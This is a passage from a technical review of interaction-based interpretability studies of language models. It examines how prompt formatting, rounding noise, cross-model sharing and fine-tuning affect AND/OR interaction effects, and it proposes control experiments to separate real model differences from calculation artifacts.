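model runs. Six variables and three steps take 960 runs, fewer than one ordinary ten-word explanation. Ten steps take 131,008. Reasoning models often write thousands of words, so researchers would have to merge sentences into larger steps or use a method such as SPEX for each score.

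Masking is a crude way to remove a step because reasoning with a gap in it is unusual text. An experimenter can instead alter the step, for example by changing "12" to "14". If the model continues with "14 − 5 = 9", it is using the written number. If it still answers 7, it may have worked out the answer before writing anything, or it may have noticed the error and recalculated.

Experiments that alter only the written reasoning can't distinguish between these explanations, and they can easily miss a step that the model uses but could do without. For model B, removing either the steps or the problem leaves the score at 6, but removing both lowers it to 0. An interaction-based explanation would represent this as a single OR interaction between the problem and the written steps, with an effect of 6. Such redundancy is likely in newer models, since Detkov and colleagues found that some of them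 can combine facts from a prompt without writing any steps.

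## Do the interactions survive a reworded prompt?

An interaction that helps to produce an answer should remain when only the prompt's formatting changes. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 open models and found that most interactions changed greatly, often even when the answer stayed the same. Either the models respond to the words differently in each version of the prompt, or the calculation produces different interactions from nearly the same behaviour. The experiments don't rule out the second explanation.

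### Fifty models and five templates

The models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues count six model families but list only five: Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM. Half of the models are from the Qwen family. The questions come from two multiple-choice collections, ARC (school science) and MMLU (many academic and professional subjects).

Each question appears in five templates. The first has "Answers:" above the options, "A." to "D." in front of them and "Answer:" at the end. The second uses "ANSWERS:" and "ANSWER:" instead, the third doubles the colons, the fourth combines both changes, and the fifth replaces "A." with "A)". Because the researchers mask only the question and its options, every template yields effects for the same sets of words, so these effects can be compared across all ten pairs of templates.

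### How the measure works

Qin and colleagues first rescale the effects for each prompt:

Ĩ(S) = sign(I(S)) · ( |I(S)| − min ) / ( max − min )

Here min and max are the smallest and largest strengths among all the AND and OR effects for that prompt.

For two templates T and T′, let U be the set of interactions whose rescaled strength exceeds 0.1 in at least one of them. The interaction-based prompt sensitivity, or IPS, is the average over all questions and pairs of templates of

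(1/|U|) Σ_{S∈U} |Ĩ(S|T) − Ĩ(S|T′)| / ( ( |Ĩ(S|T)| + |Ĩ(S|T′)| ) / 2 )

Each term is the change in an effect divided by its average strength in the two prompts. In the earlier question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which contributes 0.0166 / 0.6159, or about 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which contributes 0.5769 / 0.28845 = 2, the maximum for a term.

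Every sign reversal contributes 2, however small the effects are, so a drop from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as a swing from 1 to −1. An effect that disappears completely also contributes 2. If the figures in the example are rescaled effects, −0.0594 is too weak to be salient, so "vanished" would describe the change better than "reversed".

Rescaling can also create changes. If the strongest effect doubles and the others stay the same, rescaling halves the others, and each contributes 0.67.

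### How much the interactions changed

When the model's answer differed between two templates, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign. Another 42.6 to 47.4 percent kept their sign but more than doubled or more than halved in strength, and only 2.7 to 6.8 percent stayed similar. Choosing signs at random would also reverse half of them, so in these cases an interaction's sign under one template is almost useless for predicting its sign under the other.

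The interactions were more stable when the answer stayed the same, but most still fell into the two unstable groups. In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues show, 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions were unstable even though the answer did not change.

The average IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the best result is poor, because an effect that keeps its sign contributes 1.268 if its strength changes about 4.5-fold. Models with a lower IPS also tended to change their answers less often. Raising or lowering the 0.1 threshold hardly affected the ranking of the models.

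### Four factors that lower sensitivity

Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in models with instruction tuning (further training on instructions and responses), in larger models, and in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. These comparisons show the size of the differences:

| Factor | Models compared | IPS |
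|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3-8B, before and after | 1.66 → 1.47 |
| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 and 72 billion parameters | 1.68 → 1.27 |
| Design | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (mixture of experts) and Qwen3-4B-Instruct (dense) | 1.58 → 1.48 |

Two models were exceptions. Instruction tuning slightly raised the IPS of OLMoE-7B, from 1.71 to 1.72, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture of experts, had a lower IPS than the dense Mistral-7B-v0.3. Qin and colleagues attribute Mixtral's lower IPS to its size, since it uses 13 billion parameters per token and Mistral uses 7 billion. They therefore compared four pairs of models that use similar numbers of parameters per token, and the dense model had the lower IPS in every pair. They suggest that a mixture of experts may route the same question to different experts when the template changes slightly.

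The fourth factor is putting solved examples in the prompt. A single example accounted for most of the reduction in most models. However, the prompts with examples also begin with an instruction, absent from the original templates, to choose the best answer and give only its letter, so some of the reduction may come from that instruction. Adding the instruction to a prompt without examples would show whether it does.

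Qin and colleagues also divided the interactions by order. For a 13-word question, low-order interactions have one to four words, middle-order ones five to eight, and high-order ones nine or more. Sensitivity was lowest for low-order interactions and highest for high-order ones. All four factors mainly reduced the sensitivity of low-order interactions and made little difference to high-order ones.

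The same patterns held for the open-ended Dolly prompts, even when the researchers reworded them. One paraphrase changes "Identify" to "Select" and "bald or balding" to "losing their hair or bald". Paraphrasing is a more realistic test than doubling a colon, but the results are harder to interpret because some of the input variables change too. Comparing effects requires matching "Identify" with "Select", and the researchers don't explain how they did this in their description of the experiment.

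### Evidence that the models really respond differently

Some of the change in the interactions must be real, because the templates sometimes changed the answers. The models' internal activity changed as well. Qin and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the last layer's features under different templates ranged from 0.51 to 0.995 across models.

These measurements don't confirm the benefit of instruction tuning, though, because the tuned model had the higher similarity in only 7 of 15 pairs. Qin and colleagues conclude that comparing features is too crude to measure sensitivity. They may be right, but one of their reasons is that the results disagree with IPS, and the reliability of IPS also needs testing.

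*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) provides independent evidence. It reports that language models do not group prompts with the same meaning in their internal features, and that templates contributed more to the models' output scores than the questions did. It also sets an upper limit on how far two prompts' log-probabilities can differ. A high limit allows large differences but doesn't prove that they occur.

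A strong response to templates could also explain how interactions change while the answer stays the same. Calculating a two-word AND effect for a 13-word question requires prompts with at least 11 of the words masked. These prompts contain little besides the template, so "ANSWERS" may matter much more in them than in the complete question. The change in interactions would be real, but it would mostly reflect the model's response to prompts that nobody would write.

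The choice of output score may add to the instability. If a template makes the model more likely to begin with "The answer is", the score of the correct letter falls even if the model still prefers that option. One could instead compute interactions from a score that compares the correct letter with only the other three letters. Hua, Tang and colleagues similarly ask in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether high prompt sensitivity in ordinary accuracy tests is an inherent weakness of the models or largely a product of the evaluation.

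### How the calculation could create instability

If a new template changes every masked prompt's score by a small, random amount, the list of high-order interactions may look very different even though the model's behaviour has barely changed. This can happen because errors grow with the order of an interaction.

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) added a correction term for this reason when they extracted interactions from KataGo, a Go program. The procedure Qin and colleagues describe lacks the noise term that most later studies use, so any small irregularity in the scores carries over into the computed effects.

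Rounding is one source of such irregularities. Qin and colleagues ran all the models in FP16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 1/64. If a model's raw score for a letter is in this range, rounding typically changes it by about 0.0045 points. Independent errors of this size would add 0.02 points to a four-word AND effect and 0.4 points to a 13-word one.

Qin and colleagues write that their settings make the model give exactly the same output every time, because it always picks the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can still differ across graphics processors and batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The probability of the top token varied most in BF16, less in FP16 (both 16-bit number formats), and hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Greedy Decoding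 Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between BF16 and FP16. Results that repeat exactly on one computer still contain rounding errors.

The division between AND and OR is potentially a bigger problem, because Qin and colleagues search for it separately for each prompt. The earlier example of two independent words could be described equally well by an effect of 2 for each word, or by an AND effect and an OR effect of 2 each for the pair. If the search returns the first description for one template and the second for the other, each of the four effects appears in only one of the two lists. Each contributes 2, so the IPS is at its maximum even though no score has changed.

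The two searches that Chen and colleagues ran on BERT overlapped by 21 percent, which suggests that this can happen to some extent in practice. Starting every search from the same values may reduce the problem, but small differences between two prompts' scores could still lead to different descriptions.

### What the pattern of instability suggests

Qin and colleagues are surprised that the four factors stabilize the low-order interactions, which were already the most stable, but do little to stabilize the high-order ones. We should expect this if the high-order effects are mostly magnified noise, because better training wouldn't remove noise that comes from the calculation.

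On the other hand, the improvement in low-order interactions is some evidence of a real difference between models. Noise affects these interactions much less, and there is no obvious reason why instruction tuning would make the search for a description more reliable. But instruction tuning might strengthen the effects, in which case the same amount of noise would cause smaller relative changes.

Weak effects that happen to fall on either side of zero can't explain all of the instability. If they did, counting only stronger interactions should lower the IPS. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 lowered the IPS for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from 1.33 to 1.22, but increased it for Mistral-7B-v0.3, from 1.72 to 1.78, and for more than half of the models overall. The calculation could still be the cause, because high-order noise can be strong and a different division between AND and OR interactions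 can replace even the strongest effects.

Studies of other networks report mixed results on how noise affects interactions. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) found that, with noise added to a network's inputs, the variance of interaction effects grew roughly exponentially with their order. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) also added noise to images, but measured the noise relative to the interactions. The typical ratio was about the same for every order, and the paper concludes that noise does not explain why high-order interactions are less stable.

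If that were also true of language models, noise alone couldn't explain why high-order interactions have a higher IPS, because IPS measures relative changes too. But noise in an image changes all its masked versions in related ways, whereas rounding errors may be nearly independent from one masked prompt to the next, and high-order interactions magnify independent errors more than related ones.

### Checks that could separate the explanations

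Qin and colleagues do not report how much the interactions change when they repeat the extraction for the same prompt, which is the most important missing control. An IPS of 1.4 between templates would be little evidence of a change in the model if two extractions from one template had an IPS of 1.3, but it would be much more convincing if they had an IPS of 0.1.

Several checks would help:

| Check | If the model responds differently | If the calculation is unstable |
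|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search for one template with new starting values | Effects stay similar | Effects change substantially |
| Compare the scores of the same masked questions under two templates | Scores follow different patterns | Scores follow nearly the same pattern |
| Use one division between AND and OR for both templates | Effects still change | Many of the changes disappear |
| Calculate Fourier coefficients from the same scores | Large coefficients change | Large coefficients stay similar |

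None of these requires another model run, because the scores for all the masked questions already exist, but checking the rounding errors requires new runs in 32-bit arithmetic. If many high-order effects changed sign in those runs under the same template, their instability between templates would be weak evidence about the model.

For the third check, the simplest choice is to use only AND interactions, since the scores determine their effects uniquely. The list would be longer and still sensitive to noise, but the search couldn't switch between descriptions. A more elaborate choice is to adapt the joint search Chen and colleagues developed for comparing models. For each set of words, their main penalty counts only the largest strength across the models. With templates in place of models, an interaction that is strong under one template could also appear under the other with little added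 penalty. The search would favour shared interactions, so those that still differed would be more likely to reflect a real change in the scores.

Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than AND and OR effects. If rewording a prompt reversed the AND and OR effects but left the coefficients the same, the instability would come mainly from how the method describes the model. Large changes in the coefficients would be good evidence that the model itself responds differently to the new wording.

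### Why an earlier study found much less instability

Lou and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to their prompts, including paraphrases and new names, but found a chaotic share of only 7 to 8 percent. This figure looks so different from the IPS results mainly because the two measures are defined differently.

The chaotic share adds up interaction strengths, so it hardly changes when a weak interaction reverses sign, whereas IPS gives every salient interaction the same weight. Lou and colleagues also compare the original prompt with the average of ten versions, one of which is the original. If the versions vary independently, two of them typically differ by about 1.5 times as much as one version differs from the average.

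The studies may differ most in what they divide by. Lou and colleagues' total adds the absolute values of the foundational and reasoning parts, even when the two cancel out. Suppose an interaction has a foundational part of 5, a reasoning part of −4.2 and a chaotic part of 0.7. The chaotic share is 0.7 / 9.9, or 7 percent, but the effect nearly halves, from 1.5 in the original prompt to 0.8 in the average of the ten versions. In IPS, without rescaling, the same change would contribute 0.7 / 1.15, or 0.61.

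Such cancellation is probably common in their data, because adding the premise mostly weakened the high-order interactions. Many interactions could therefore have changed by a large relative amount even with a chaotic share of 7 percent. To find out whether paraphrasing disturbs interactions less than formatting does, researchers would have to calculate both measures for the same models and questions.

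## Do different models share interactions, and what does fine-tuning change?

If two models respond to the same combination of words, that combination is less likely to be an accident of one model's training or of one search for interactions. Chen and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to choose among the many descriptions that fit a model's scores equally well. Two 2026 studies go further and treat sharing as a sign of quality. One compares interactions across existing models, and the other tracks them during fine-tuning.

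### Extracting interactions from several models together

An ordinary search minimizes the total strength of one model's interactions. The joint search of Chen and colleagues handles several models at once and minimizes

Σ_S max_i |I_i(S)| + α Σ_S Σ_i |I_i(S)|

where I_i(S) is the effect of the word set S in model i, α is between 0 and 1, and AND and OR effects count separately. The first part counts only the largest effect for each set, so once one model has a strong effect, the others can have one too at little extra cost. The second part stops the search from adding redundant interactions that the first part wouldn't penalize.

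On three pairs of models (two versions of BERT, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA, and two image classifiers), the joint search found more shared interactions than separate searches did, but its explanations were slightly less sparse. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones.

A joint search can remove false differences, which arise when separate searches describe the same behaviour in two ways. But it can also create false similarities. Take two of the invented models from the first table above. In model A, either word is enough for 4 points. In model B, each word adds 2 points independently. Model A's shortest description is an OR effect of 4 for the pair. Model B has two equally short descriptions, and the joint search has to choose between them:

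| Description of model B | Sum of the largest effects across A and B | Shared interaction |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 2 for each word | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | None |
| An AND effect of 2 and an OR effect of 2 for the pair | 4 + 2 = 6 | OR effect of the pair |

The second part of the penalty is the same for both descriptions, so the search chooses the second one and finds a shared OR interaction, even though the words in model B don't substitute for each other. More sharing after a joint search is therefore weak evidence that the models are alike.

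### What separately trained models have in common

Lou and colleagues (2026) extracted each model's interactions separately, so their results don't have this problem. They compared selected pairs from 16 open models, which ranged from BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. Their prompts were the beginnings of 20 sentences from financial texts (the AdaptLLM finance tasks) and 20 from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). They used ten words of each prompt as input variables. For each pair of models, they explained the next token that the two models together ranked highest.

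An interaction counts as shared if it is salient in both models and its effect has the same sign. The strengths may differ. To measure cancellation, the researchers use the uncancelled-effect ratio,

ρ = |Σ I(S)| / Σ |I(S)|

which is 1 if all the effects point the same way and 0 if they offset each other completely. Effects of 3 and −1 give 2/4, or 0.5.

| | Shared interactions | Non-shared interactions |
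|---|---|---|
| Number per prompt | 2 to 22 | 58 to 78 |
| Order | Mostly low | More often high |
| Average effect | Stronger | Weaker |
| Cancellation | Weak | Strong |

Lou and colleagues measure how much of the score the shared interactions explain. They sum the shared and non-shared effects separately, then divide the size of the shared sum by the combined size of both sums. Among the more advanced models, this share averaged between 61 and 77 percent on the financial texts. It was lower for older or weaker models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Results were similar on the Wikipedia texts. The researchers suggest that advanced models are converging on a common set of patterns, though they call the work preliminary.

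Some of this sharing is more than chance would produce. The counts at each end of the ranges in the table add up to 80, so the researchers apparently kept 80 interactions per model. If two models each had 80 interactions picked at random from the 2,046 possible ones, they would share about three on average, about 1.6 of them with the same sign. Sharing 22 interactions is far above that level, but sharing two is not.

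However, this baseline is too low if both models prefer small sets of words. If all 80 interactions in each model had at most three words, random picks would produce about nine shared interactions. The same arithmetic helps explain why shared interactions have a low order. Ten words form 45 pairs but 252 sets of five, so two models that each pick ten sets at random will share about two if they pick pairs, but usually none if they pick sets of five.

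We should also expect some of the weaker cancellation, because a few effects cancel less completely than many do. With random signs and equal strengths, five effects leave 38 percent of their strength uncancelled on average, and 70 effects leave about 10 percent. Requiring shared effects to have the same sign in both models weakens cancellation further. Suppose 60 percent of each model's effects are positive, again with equal strengths, and the two models' signs are unrelated. Among the sets that are salient in both models, 36 percent are positive in both and 16 percent are negative in both, so 69 percent of the shared effects are positive. This raises ρ from 0.20 to 0.38, even though the models agree only in their general tendency to favour the token.

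Choosing tokens that are likely continuations under both models encourages that tendency. A useful baseline would be to shuffle the ten words in one model's list, keep the order, sign and strength of every interaction, and recount the shared interactions.

The comparison also needs a control for the search itself. The most similar models shared 22 of 80 interactions, or about 28 percent, which is not much more than the 21 percent overlap between the two searches on a single BERT model. The figures aren't directly comparable because the conditions differed, but many "non-shared" interactions could result from the search rather than from a difference between the models.

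These effects explain the trend among advanced models less easily, since the same rules apply to every pair. But BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, not to continue a text, so they may differ from the others because of their training task rather than because they are weaker. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is a fine-tuned Llama model, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B isn't evidence of convergence between families. The high similarity among Qwen, Gemma and GLM models is better evidence.

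### What fine-tuning removes and adds

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model on prompts paired with the desired responses. It sometimes improves large models and sometimes makes them worse on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain this by tracking interactions during training.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on GoEmotions (about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion), two on Unilaw-R1-Data (legal questions) and one on Dolly. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used LoRA adapters of rank 8 and went through the training data 30 times.

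Interactions fall into three groups at each stage of fine-tuning. Removed interactions were salient before fine-tuning but no longer are. Preserved interactions have been salient from the start through every stage so far. All other salient interactions are new. An interaction that drops even slightly below the threshold at one stage and later returns counts as new, so the preserved group can never grow.

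The training had two phases. In the first, which lasted about 1,000 training steps, the models lost many interactions and gained few. In the second, much longer phase, they lost hardly any more but gained a great many:

| Interactions | Order | Cancellation | Shared with a comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Mostly high | Almost complete | Almost none |
| Preserved | Mostly low | Weakest | More than half of their strength in most cases |
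| New in the first phase | Lower than in the second | Weaker than in the second | More than in the second |
| New in the second phase | Mostly high | Strong | Few |

During the second phase, the gap between training loss and test loss grew. Loss is a penalty for giving the desired response a low probability. A growing gap is a common sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that this benefit ends quickly.

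The timing is good evidence that something in the models changed. An unstable search alone should produce new interactions as fast as old ones disappear, which did not happen in the first phase. But it is less clear that the removed interactions were noise.

The evidence that the removed interactions don't generalize comes from one comparison model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. If fine-tuning removed a useful interaction from both models, the measure would count it as non-generalizable because the comparison model no longer had it. A fairer test would use the comparison model as it was before fine-tuning. "Generalizable" is also a strong word for an interaction found in one other model on the same prompt, and for the legal data, that model came from the same family.

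Each training step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000. That is slightly more than one pass through GoEmotions and more than four through Dolly's 15,000 examples. Most of the second phase therefore repeated examples the model had already seen, so it isn't surprising that dozens of repetitions led to overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues infer that collecting large datasets for fine-tuning may bring little extra value. But they trained for longer on the same examples, which doesn't show what more examples would do. A test would hold the number of training steps fixed and compare many fresh examples with repeated ones.

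All the models had also already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the results describe a further round of fine-tuning and don't show whether the first round mainly removes noise. The first round may have different effects, since Qin and colleagues found that it usually made interactions less sensitive to a prompt's formatting.

Zhang and colleagues offer one more test, which they interpret as showing that preserved interactions are sufficient for basic inference. They add up the effects of one group of interactions, treat the sum s as the log-odds of the right token, and calculate the loss:

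loss = log(1 + e^(−s))

Preserved interactions and those that emerged early gave a lower loss than the other groups, but this is mostly the cancellation result again. A group whose effects add up to 3 has a loss of 0.05, while any group whose effects cancel out has a loss of about 0.69, however strong the effects are. The calculation doesn't remove anything from the model or produce a new answer.

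### Is a shared interaction a reliable one?

Agreement between models is good evidence against random errors. Suppose each of two models has an 80 percent chance of learning a particular valid pattern and a 10 percent chance of learning a particular accidental one. If the models learn independently, both will have the valid pattern 64 percent of the time and the accidental one only 1 percent of the time.

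Agreement between models doesn't rule out an error that the training data encourage. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may all pick up the same misleading association. If each model has an 80 percent chance of learning it, the models are as likely to share it as they are to share a valid pattern with the same chance of being learned.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Agreement between models was therefore a poor guarantee of correctness. Shared training text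 need not explain all of the shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys may contain errors.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes the trend in the cross-model study ambiguous. Advanced models may share more interactions because they have learned more valid patterns, because they have learned the same flawed ones, or both.

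The leaderboard data cover answers, not interactions, but interactions can be wrong in the same way. In the Andy and Bob case, the word "death", which refers to the death Bob caused, lowered the score of the charge against Andy in both legal models. The models used different languages and scored different charges, so the formal definition of a shared interaction doesn't quite apply. Still, a single-word effect with the same sign in two models would be reliable by the cross-model study's standard, whereas this one was unreliable according to the lawyers' labels.

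That example is also evidence against the assumption that low-order interactions are the reliable ones. Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that such interactions are more robust to noise and transfer better between models. But part of that robustness comes from the formula, which magnifies errors in high-order effects, and a stable effect can be consistently wrong. Suppose a lease says a tenant may keep a cat only if the landlord agrees in writing. A model that responds to "may keep" and "cat" but ignores the condition has a simple, stable pattern and will often give the wrong answer.

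The research group interprets low-order interactions in opposite ways in different papers. In the legal study, Chen and colleagues take the dominance of low-order interactions as a sign that models guess from local cues. In the studies of shared interactions and fine-tuning, the group treats low order as a sign of quality. Both interpretations can be right for different interactions, but then we can't use order alone to decide which ones to trust.

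To test whether sharing is linked to correctness, researchers could compare the proportion of the score that comes from shared interactions on questions that two models both answer correctly and on questions where both choose the same wrong option. If the proportion is as high for the wrong answers, sharing doesn't indicate that an answer is right. The cross-model study can't test this because most of its prompts are sentence beginnings with no single correct continuation.

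### Would acting on these measures improve answers?

None of these studies removes non-shared interactions and checks whether the answers improve. In 2024, Chen and colleagues listed the use of generalizable interactions to improve performance as an open problem, and the two newer studies don't solve it.

An interaction may not correspond to any particular component of the network, so it would be difficult to remove from the network, but researchers could leave it out of the calculation. For a multiple-choice question, they could compute the interactions for each option in two models, add only the shared effects to the score with every input variable masked, and choose the option with the highest total. One run on a masked prompt gives the probabilities of all the options, so ten input variables would need only 1,024 runs per model.

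If this gave more correct answers than either model alone, it would be evidence that non-shared interactions are harmful. Averaging the two models' scores should serve as one control, since combining models can improve accuracy without using interactions. Keeping the strongest interactions, shared or not, would be another useful control, because shared interactions tend to be strong.

Early stopping is closer to practical use. Zhang and colleagues propose ending fine-tuning when new interactions become numerous, cancel each other out and no longer appear in another model. They show that this happens while the gap between training and test loss grows, but they don't stop a model at that point and compare its answers with those of a model trained for longer.

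A growing gap between training and test loss isn't always a reason to stop fine-tuning. If training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while test loss falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4, but the model has improved on new examples. Zhang and colleagues also report that preserved interactions keep getting stronger after the first 1,000 steps. They consider strengthening good interactions a benefit of fine-tuning, so stopping at that point could lose some of that benefit.

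The usual way to decide when to stop fine-tuning is to measure loss on examples kept out of training and stop when it no longer improves. This takes one model run per example, while computing interactions takes about a thousand, and identifying shared interactions also requires a second fine-tuned model. Computing interactions would be worthwhile only if it found a better stopping point. To test this, researchers could save the model at regular intervals during fine-tuning, choose one version by each method, and compare the two versions' accuracy on new questions and on tasks the model could already do.

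Interactions might be most useful for finding faults that ordinary test loss doesn't show. For example, if a legal model judges defendants partly by other people's acts, and this shortcut also works on the test cases, the test loss will still be low. But the proposed stopping signal could miss the fault too, because a simple shortcut would count as a reliable interaction if another model also learned it from the same data.
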